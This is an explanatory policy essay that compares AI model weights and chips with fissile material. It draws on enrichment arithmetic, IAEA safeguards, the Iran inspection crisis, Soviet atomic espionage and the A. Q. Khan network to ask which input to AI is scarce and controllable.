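# Copyable Model Weights and Fissile Material: What Is Scarce in Building Decisive AI and Nuclear Capability

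## What does it mean to compare model weights with fissile material?

People who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and one such comparison is between the ingredients each requires. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons chiefly by controlling that material. An AI model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training, and the code that runs them. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes a great quantity of specialised chips, but the resulting weights are stored in a file that anyone with read access can copy. Whether similar controls could work on AI depends largely on which ingredient of AI is treated as the counterpart of fissile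 material.

### Uranium, weights and chips

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 (U-235), the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a large enough mass, packed tightly enough, this chain reaction accelerates until the mass explodes. Natural uranium cannot explode this way because less than 1 percent of it is U-235, and nearly all the rest is a heavier isotope that cannot sustain the reaction. Producers therefore enrich it, usually in centrifuges, to raise the share of U-235. Above 20 percent it counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90 percent. A bomb can also be made with plutonium, which forms inside reactors. A state extracts it by reprocessing spent fuel, as Klyman and Piliero explain in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024).

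A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out close to random. During training, the developer's computers pass a piece of text through the network, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer loads the weights onto chips and passes a new question through them without changing them.

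Training a model and serving it to a mass market both require a data centre, but running one private copy does not. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) guessed that a single copy of a trained model might need only a few dozen chips, or a handful of servers, compared with the tens of thousands of chips in an AI supercomputer. Companies still use most of their computing power for inference because they run many copies for many users. Amazon's cloud division once put inference at 90 percent of its workload.

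### Proliferation and polarity

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to new holders. Polarity is the number of leading powers in a system, which may be one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or several (multipolar). Either can change without the other. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The Cold War then became a contest between two superpowers, even as Britain, France and China built their own nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, refers to three nuclear "peers". India, Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but are not in that group.

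Officials and experts who anticipate an AI that surpasses people in every field often look to the short American nuclear monopoly for lessons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage that AI might give a state. Either would be decisive in the ordinary sense of the word. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to its will.

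Copying a model immediately adds another holder. It is much less clear whether the new holder becomes a leading power, since that depends heavily on what it can do with the model and for how long.

### Rival and excludable goods

The comparison between weights and fissile material depends on two properties economists use to classify goods, rivalry and excludability. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989), a founding work of modern growth theory, gives the standard definitions. A good is rival if its use by one person or firm rules out its use by another. It is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law. For example, encryption or legal penalties for copying can make software excludable.

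Fissile material is strictly rival. A kilogram of plutonium in one warhead can't be used in another, and detonation destroys it. Chips are also rival, because each can do only so much computing at a time, but they survive use and their owner can rent them out by the hour. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with training data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share without giving them up.

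| Good | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| HEU and plutonium | Yes; a weapon consumes them | Yes; radiation also helps inspectors detect them |
| AI chips | Yes, though they survive use | Yes; whoever holds a chip can cut off its users |
| Weights that a developer keeps secret | No | Partly, for as long as nobody steals or leaks them |
| Published weights | No | No |
| Written ideas, such as a training method or a bomb design | No | Weakly; secrecy and law both tend to fail over time |
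| Skill in a person's head | Yes | Yes |

Romer's example of the ability to add helps explain the last row. That ability belongs to a body that can be in only one place, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A written design isn't tied to a body, so a photocopier or a disk drive can reproduce it for a trivial fraction of what it cost to create. Governments have found written ideas hard to restrict. In the 1970s the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, which Sastry and colleagues cite as a warning for anyone who hopes to control AI algorithms.

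Romer also put the distinction into an equation. Let F(A, X) be what a producer turns out with non-rival inputs A and rival inputs X. Then, for any multiplier λ,

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

He gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000 a year, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design.

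The equation fits a copied model fairly well if A is the weights and X is the chips that run them. Copying the weights is enough to get all of A, and the work the model can then do is proportional to the chips available. In the nuclear case, A is the bomb's design and X is the fissile material, so by this test weights are more like the design than the material.

Model weights are an unusual kind of blueprint, however. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research showing that access to nuclear design information was often not enough to produce a weapon. Published weights, they argue, would let someone with moderate machine learning expertise skip the huge computation that training requires, and they find no obvious nuclear parallel for that. Part of the explanation is how much work remains before the first unit of output. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the fissile material,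 which is the hardest step, while someone who steals a model needs servers to run it. Weights are the product of the expensive stage of production, as highly enriched uranium is the product of the centrifuges, but weights can be copied at almost no cost.

### Which input is scarce?

Authors disagree about which part of AI corresponds to uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues say it is the chips, and want states to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues compare two production chains. In one, miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which a plant then enriches. In the other, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model. They correct this comparison in a footnote, noting that the processing happens in the chips, so a chip is closer to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On that reading,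 enriched uranium corresponds to the trained model, meaning its weights.

The footnote seems right about the engineering, but it does not settle what a government should try to withhold. For that purpose, an input is scarce if denying it would stop the project, a narrower sense than the economic one, which covers nearly anything with a price. The bomb had one dominant scarce input, fissile material. A programme also needed a design, engineers, conventional explosives and a means of delivery, but nothing could replace the fissile material. Klyman and Piliero see AI as dependent in the same way on advanced chips, without which there is no end product.

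Fissile material has at least two other possible counterparts in AI, model weights and know-how. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end-product of a developer's whole investment and warns that an adversary who stole them could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. Know-how includes both the ideas that researchers could write down and the skill that they could not. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect all of these, treating chips and research ideas as inputs, and weights and finished systems as outputs.

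A company needs both chips and know-how to train a model. One that has both doesn't need anyone else's weights, because it can train its own. A thief who has the weights can do without most of the chips and much of the know-how, because the training is already done. Denying access to weights therefore stops only thieves, and denying chips in bulk mainly stops companies that would train their own models. Nuclear programmes also had several routes, since a state could enrich uranium, make plutonium, or conceivably steal either, but every route required obtaining physical material that only one party could hold at a time.

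The comparison also depends on the project, because a copy of the weights helps much more with running this year's best model than with building next year's.

### Where the comparison came from

The nuclear comparison predates the current generation of chatbots. In 2019, Bill Gates called AI and nuclear technology rare cases of something both promising and dangerous, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* recounts. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI later called for an international body on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as an example. In Washington, the favourite precedent is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. A congressional commission on relations with China recommended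 a similar programme for AI in 2024, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, collects these examples and judges that the nuclear analogy has beaten at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

Some of these speakers use the Manhattan Project as a model for winning a race, some use the IAEA as a model for inspection, and others use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a model for denial. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states that accept verifiable safety and security practices could buy the most advanced chips in quantity. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also had denial in mind when he likened selling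 advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). If a chip is like a centrifuge, selling enrichment equipment would be a closer comparison, though still an alarming one.

The comparison has also drawn objections. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that AI and nuclear fission have similar consequences but notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are out. By October 2026, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) had discussed why the AI industry's leading figures so often compare AI to the bomb.

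Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is the fullest survey of the scholarly literature on this comparison. It reviews 43 English-language works, found through academic databases and web searches, that draw on nuclear history or institutions to derive lessons for AI. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Earlier studies tended to focus on the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists foresaw the bomb and argued over secrecy, while more recent ones focus on the NPT, the IAEA and arms control treaties. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history changes before researchers have finished studying the previous one.

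Hatz's central finding is that authors often use the analogy for purposes that do not depend on close similarity. Some borrow vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side could destroy the other, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals would sabotage it. Others look for warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American superiority. Several authors conclude that AI proposals that freeze one country's lead will also be rejected. Differences between the two technologies can be useful here too, because policymakers can learn from them which nuclear remedies not to copy. Other authors use the radical plans of the 1940s to show that serious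 people once considered giving up national control of a technology and might do so again.

This is a fair defence of the literature, but it is limited by how Hatz chose the works. The review left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and those that make no recommendation for AI. It is therefore better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether the comparison is sound. One use in the review does rely on similarity. Several of the works apply the logic of controlling fissile material to chips. This kind of control works only if the input is rival, its holders can keep it from others, and a determined buyer or thief can find no substitute. Chips meet the first two conditions, but copied weights put the third in doubt, at least for anyone content to run a model that someone else has trained.

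## How does fissile material limit who can build a bomb?

Every nuclear explosive, from a simple fission bomb to a modern thermonuclear warhead, needs fissile material, most commonly HEU or plutonium, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Neither can be mined, so a state has to produce the material by one of two industrial routes.

### The uranium route

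Enrichment relies on a weight difference of about 1 percent between U-235 and the heavier isotope, U-238. Chemistry is little help in separating them because they react in almost the same way. A conversion plant first turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. Operators feed the gas into a centrifuge, a tall, thin cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain U-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in U-235.

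A single machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. Each stage sends the richer gas forward to the next stage and the poorer gas back to the previous one. The cascade produces an enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails. If the product is meant for a weapon, another plant converts it into metal.

The machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). A state that can make such fuel itself can also reach weapons grade by enriching it further.

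### The plutonium route

A reactor makes plutonium from the U-238 in its fuel. When a U-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes U-239, which decays into neptunium and then, over several days, into plutonium-239. Operators take the fuel out and leave it under water while the most intense radioactivity dies away. Then they reprocess it by remote control behind thick shielding, chopping it up, dissolving it in acid and using solvents to extract the plutonium. Plutonium can be separated from uranium chemically because the two are different elements, but the work is difficult because the fuel would kill an unprotected worker.

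The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it. This isotope emits neutrons that can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early, so a state that wants weapons-grade plutonium unloads its fuel much sooner than an electricity company would. Early unloading is one of the signs inspectors look for.

### How much is enough?

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which would need further enrichment. The agency uses these planning figures to derive its inspection goals, and they include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* corrects the frequent description of them as the minimum needed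 for a device.

Critics think these values are much too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and designers have improved on it since. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, called the values for HEU and plutonium technically indefensible and proposed cutting them by a factor of about eight, which would bring them down to roughly 3 kg of U-235 and 1 kg of plutonium.

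The threshold for low-enriched uranium also looks generous. The same paper considers 375 kg of uranium at 20 percent, which contains 75 kg of U-235, or one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, nearly three significant quantities of HEU.

A novice would need more material than an experienced weapons laboratory, so no single threshold is right for every state. But if the NRDC is even roughly right, inspectors who reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium could still miss the loss of enough for a bomb. This criticism affects how sensitive the controls must be, but a state with no fissile material still cannot build a bomb.

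### The arithmetic of enrichment

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts with the quantities of uranium. Let F be the mass of the feed, P the product and W the tails, with x standing for the fraction of U-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W, and no U-235 disappears either, which gives

F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W).

The work then depends on a "value function",

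V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. The separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F).

A state that wants one significant quantity, 25 kg of U-235, in uranium enriched to 90 percent needs 27.8 kg of product, which as metal is smaller than a football. Natural uranium is 0.711 percent U-235. If the plant leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, the first equation gives a feed of about 6,060 kg, of which some 6,035 kg ends up as tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU. A fairly basic centrifuge performs about 5 SWU a year, so the state needs 6 tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 1,000 centrifuges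 running for a year.

On the NRDC's lower threshold, the same sum gives about 670 SWU, or some 130 centrifuges for a year.

Most of this work comes early in the enrichment process. The table shows the work needed to produce uranium containing the same 25 kg of U-235 at different enrichment levels, again with 0.3 percent tails.

| Enrichment | Total uranium | Work from natural uranium | Share of the work for 90 percent |
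|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 percent | 556 kg | 3,460 SWU | 65 percent |
| 20 percent | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89 percent |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100 percent |

The ratio of atoms helps explain this pattern. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 4.5 percent U-235 there are 21, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. At 20 percent there are four, and at 60 percent there is less than one on average.

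The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for ten weapons if enriched further, which agrees with the table's figure of 42 kg per weapon. If all of it was at 60 percent, the stock represents about 55,000 SWU, or 11,000 years of work by one centrifuge producing 5 SWU a year.

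The stock therefore matters even though the attacks wrecked the plants that made it. Bombing a centrifuge hall stops future enrichment but doesn't undo the enrichment already done. A small cascade that left tails of 20 percent would need only about 60 SWU to get 25 kg of U-235 at 90 percent from material at 60 percent, little more than 1 percent of the enrichment work needed when starting from natural uranium.

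### Was material really the bottleneck?

The Manhattan Project's accounts are good evidence that fissile material was the main constraint on building a bomb. The project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* attributes $1,188 million of that to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the main plants enriched uranium, and $390 million to Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium. Together these two sites took about 84 percent of the money. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, took $74 million, or about 4 percent.

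Those shares probably exaggerate what a later programme would have to spend on material. Nobody in 1942 knew which method of enrichment would work, so the project paid for several at once. One plant at Oak Ridge forced uranium gas through porous barriers and cost $512 million, another separated the isotopes with magnets and cost $478 million, and a third used heat and cost $16 million. A state with a proven centrifuge design can avoid that duplication. But even if Oak Ridge had cost a quarter as much, the two production sites would still have cost about nine times as much as Los Alamos.

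The other main evidence is an American test of how hard the design was. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts began to talk of the "Nth country problem", meaning that some unknown number of others might follow. In May 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. It chose two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who worked part-time. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on nuclear weapons before.

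To avoid helping the physicists by accident, the laboratory accepted their requests for calculations and simulated test results only in writing. In person, they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core until it can sustain a chain reaction. They acknowledged that they could have finished a uranium gun design, the type used at Hiroshima, much sooner, but they found implosion more interesting and thought it had more potential. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

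The physicists completed their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They learned how good it was only later, when Livermore's James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck.

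Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, also estimated what the imaginary country would have had to build. A 200-megawatt reactor would yield about 50 kg of plutonium a year, or six significant quantities. The reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and need several hundred staff. Frank describes plutonium as the major expense of the weapon and expects its production to limit the pace of the whole programme, so much that the weapons factory would usually run only one shift a day.

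The experiment is limited as evidence, partly because nobody built the device. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not, and they had the staff of a weapons laboratory to run calculations for them. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey less than people imagined, because understanding is much harder to transfer than documents. So a small, talented and well-supported team could design a bomb, and most governments could assemble such a team, but building a reactor and a reprocessing plant was a much larger undertaking.

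### Why governments can control it

Fissile material used in one weapon can't be used in another, so each additional weapon requires more of it, and inspectors can weigh what a state holds. Processing the material also tends to leave radioactive particles, which inspectors can collect on a cloth and identify in a laboratory. The IAEA's case against Iran before the 2025 war grew out of uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, as The Jerusalem Post explains.

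Production also takes large facilities, and plutonium production is harder to hide than uranium enrichment. A reactor gives off heat that satellites can see, and reprocessing releases telltale gases. Enrichment became easier to hide once centrifuges replaced the giant plants of the 1940s. Centrifuges use little electricity, and a plant big enough to produce material for a bomb a year can fit inside an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel. HEU emits only weak radiation, so a detector at a border may miss it.

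Newcomers are limited because other states own and guard the fissile material, not because the world is short of it. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates that the world had about 1,810 tonnes at the beginning of 2025, including about 1,240 tonnes of HEU that had not been in a reactor and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium (plutonium already extracted from spent fuel). The plutonium alone comes to more than 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

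Much of the plutonium is civilian. Britain stores 140.9 tonnes, including 21.7 tonnes that belong to Japan, and Russia declares 66.1 tonnes, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). These stocks decay slowly, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

Outsiders know some of these numbers much better than others. As of March 2026, China had not submitted its civilian plutonium reports for any year since 2016, when it declared 40.9 kg. Military stocks are even more uncertain. Even so, analysts at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, base their estimates of nuclear arsenals partly on how much plutonium and HEU each state has probably produced.

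### Safeguards accounting

IAEA safeguards apply to nuclear material much as an audit applies to money. The operator of a plant keeps records, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. At the end of each accounting period the operator takes a physical inventory and calculates the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and then finds 119 kg on hand, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. The difference might be due to theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error.

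Inspectors at a reactor can count the sealed fuel assemblies, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never reach zero. A reprocessing plant can be expected to measure its plutonium to within about 1 percent. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, the uncertainty over a year is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also seals containers, films the places where material could leave, and asks operators of large plants to balance their material accounts more than once a year, so that a smaller amount is in doubt each time.

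This kind of accounting would be of little use against the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in the inventory.

Inspectors also have to notice a loss in time for governments to respond. The IAEA bases its detection goals on how quickly a state could turn the missing material into bomb parts. It aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within about one month for separated plutonium or fresh HEU, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The agency estimates that a prepared state could make weapon components from plutonium or HEU metal in seven to ten days, so detecting the loss within a month could still be too late.

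By November 2026, inspectors had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months. Attacks on its nuclear facilities began on 13 June 2025, the day the IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Attacks hit nuclear facilities again in the war that broke out on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

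The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to up to 60 percent remains at one site, which would be nearly five significant quantities. It cannot confirm this or say what happened to the rest. On 9 September 2026 its board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action there.

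Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It had let inspectors into only Bushehr, which the attacks had not damaged. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's uranium stock (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The phrase means that the chain of measurements, seals and camera records has broken. If inspectors return, they will have to find the uranium and measure it again. Any shortfall could be material that the bombs buried or that Iran has hidden. Washington has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

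## How well did control of fissile material work?

Governments began trying to control nuclear material before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, starting with the ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set out to buy up the world's uranium so that other countries, especially the Soviet Union, would have none to enrich.

### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves first had to find out where the uranium was. The staff of a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, went through tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development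 Trust* (2014). The Trust's most valuable acquisition was the entire output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which it secured in 1945. According to the National Park Service, the mine's owner, Union Minière, supplied about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's uranium.

In a secret letter of December 1945, Groves reported that the Combined Development Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). That figure covered working mines, which were few because uranium had little use before the war except in a yellow pigment. Groves also wrote that complete control was impossible. He estimated that the group held only 35 percent of the low-grade deposits that a government might mine, regardless of cost, in ten years or more, and that the rest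 were in Russia and Argentina.

Groves expected a long American monopoly. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. Two months later he told the Senate that it would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares these forecasts with those of physicists, most of whom did not know about the ore monopoly. Leo Szilard guessed six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five, counting from 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

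The CIA was wrong too, largely because it believed the Soviet Union was short of uranium ore. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a January 1947 report from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that the plant was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of such purity was to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was enough for perhaps 60 tons of metal a month. The CIA's analysts concluded that the Soviet programme could not be that big because the country's known ore reserves could not support it. Five days before the Soviet test, the agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

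The Soviet Union was indeed short of uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) recounts that Soviet scientists had only 1.5 tons of it at the end of 1940, and that the secret police counted just 430 tons of available ore in spring 1945. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the ore that the Americans controlled could exceed 50 percent.

Occupied Europe supplied much of the uranium the Soviet project lacked. In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed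 more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

The ore monopoly therefore slowed the Soviet project without stopping it. Gordin lists the uranium shortage among the main causes of delay, along with ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians. In his view, Groves identified the obstacles correctly but did not allow for Stalin's ability to force the economy to serve the bomb, however much the population suffered. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to ore, because Kurchatov, who first promised a bomb for 1947, had other difficulties too. According to Holloway, problems with plutonium production later forced the project to shut down its first production reactor for a time.

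### What the spies saved

While Groves was buying ore, Soviet agents were collecting the bomb's design. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, the porous-barrier method of enrichment, and in August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos to work on the bomb itself. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, passed on sketches of the moulds for its explosive lenses. Fuchs's reports on plutonium were especially valuable because the Soviets had no sample to test and could not otherwise have known that it emits neutrons spontaneously, which complicates bomb design. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, were under pressure to finish quickly, so they based their first bomb on the American plutonium design.

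Several estimates exist of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for the US Congress, says four suspected or proven spies together saved it at least 18 months, but accepts that it could have built a bomb unaided. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put Fuchs's contribution at between one and two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said one or two years at most, in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports a looser estimate from Holloway of months or even years.

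These estimates are all guesses about what would have happened without the stolen information. But American officials had a motive to exaggerate the damage and Soviet physicists had a motive to play it down, so their agreement on one to two years is some evidence for that figure. The physicists also published their secret records in the 1990s, after former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports that the physicists admitted the stolen information had kept them from pursuing dead ends, but pointed out that it left many questions open.

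Stolen information could not give the Soviets fissile material. Fuchs had complete access to the wartime research on gaseous diffusion, which became the only enrichment process in use at Oak Ridge, yet the Soviets produced no HEU until 1951. Holloway says they would have tested a uranium gun-type bomb first if they had had HEU sooner. Their choice of bomb depended on which material was ready, even though they had information about both.

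Soviet leaders were also slow to use some of what they received. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, while the German army was advancing on the city. Nobody acted on it for about a year, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. When Kurchatov saw it, he recognised the work of very good physicists. He had to conceal where his information came from, so his colleagues spent time working out results he already had.

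### The Khan network

The best-known later theft was of designs for centrifuges, which make fissile material. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) gives the dates. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo without the proper clearance. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the Dutch partner in Urenco gave him two advanced German centrifuge designs to translate and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

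In the 1960s the Americans insisted that the Netherlands and other countries classify centrifuge technology, partly because they feared that a foreigner would get hold of the designs, according to Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021).

Khan's list of suppliers may have been more useful than his drawings. Pakistan was buying components from Urenco's European suppliers by August 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands, and first enriched uranium in April 1978. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood 2009) summarises a television interview in which Khan said that enrichment reached 90 percent by early 1983 and that he declared a weapon ready in December 1984, nine years after he left the Netherlands. Khan had reason to exaggerate his record, but Laufer also writes that Pakistan was producing enough HEU for a bomb by the mid-1980s.

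The theft may even have slowed Pakistan down. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had already abandoned the design, and Khan's plans were incomplete, partly wrong, and did not explain why the designers had chosen a particular material or tolerance. Pakistan dropped a plan for a simpler centrifuge to pursue Khan's. Montgomery cites an estimate from Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the Pakistani machine took six years to complete, while simpler centrifuges that countries developed themselves took an average of two. The comparison is not quite fair, because a more complex machine takes longer to build but can also do more enrichment once it works. It is still good evidence that a stolen design does not always save time.

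In the 1980s Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and his network sold centrifuge technology abroad. Some transfers, especially those to North Korea, remain uncertain. The table draws on Laufer and Montgomery.

| Customer | Reported supplies | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from the late 1980s | More than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies by 1995 | No test of a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009 |
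| Libya, from 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more, and blueprints for a bomb | Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 |
| North Korea, from about 1997 | Discarded centrifuges, drawings and technical data, perhaps in exchange for missile technology | A plutonium bomb test in 2006, and home-made centrifuges probably by 2009 |

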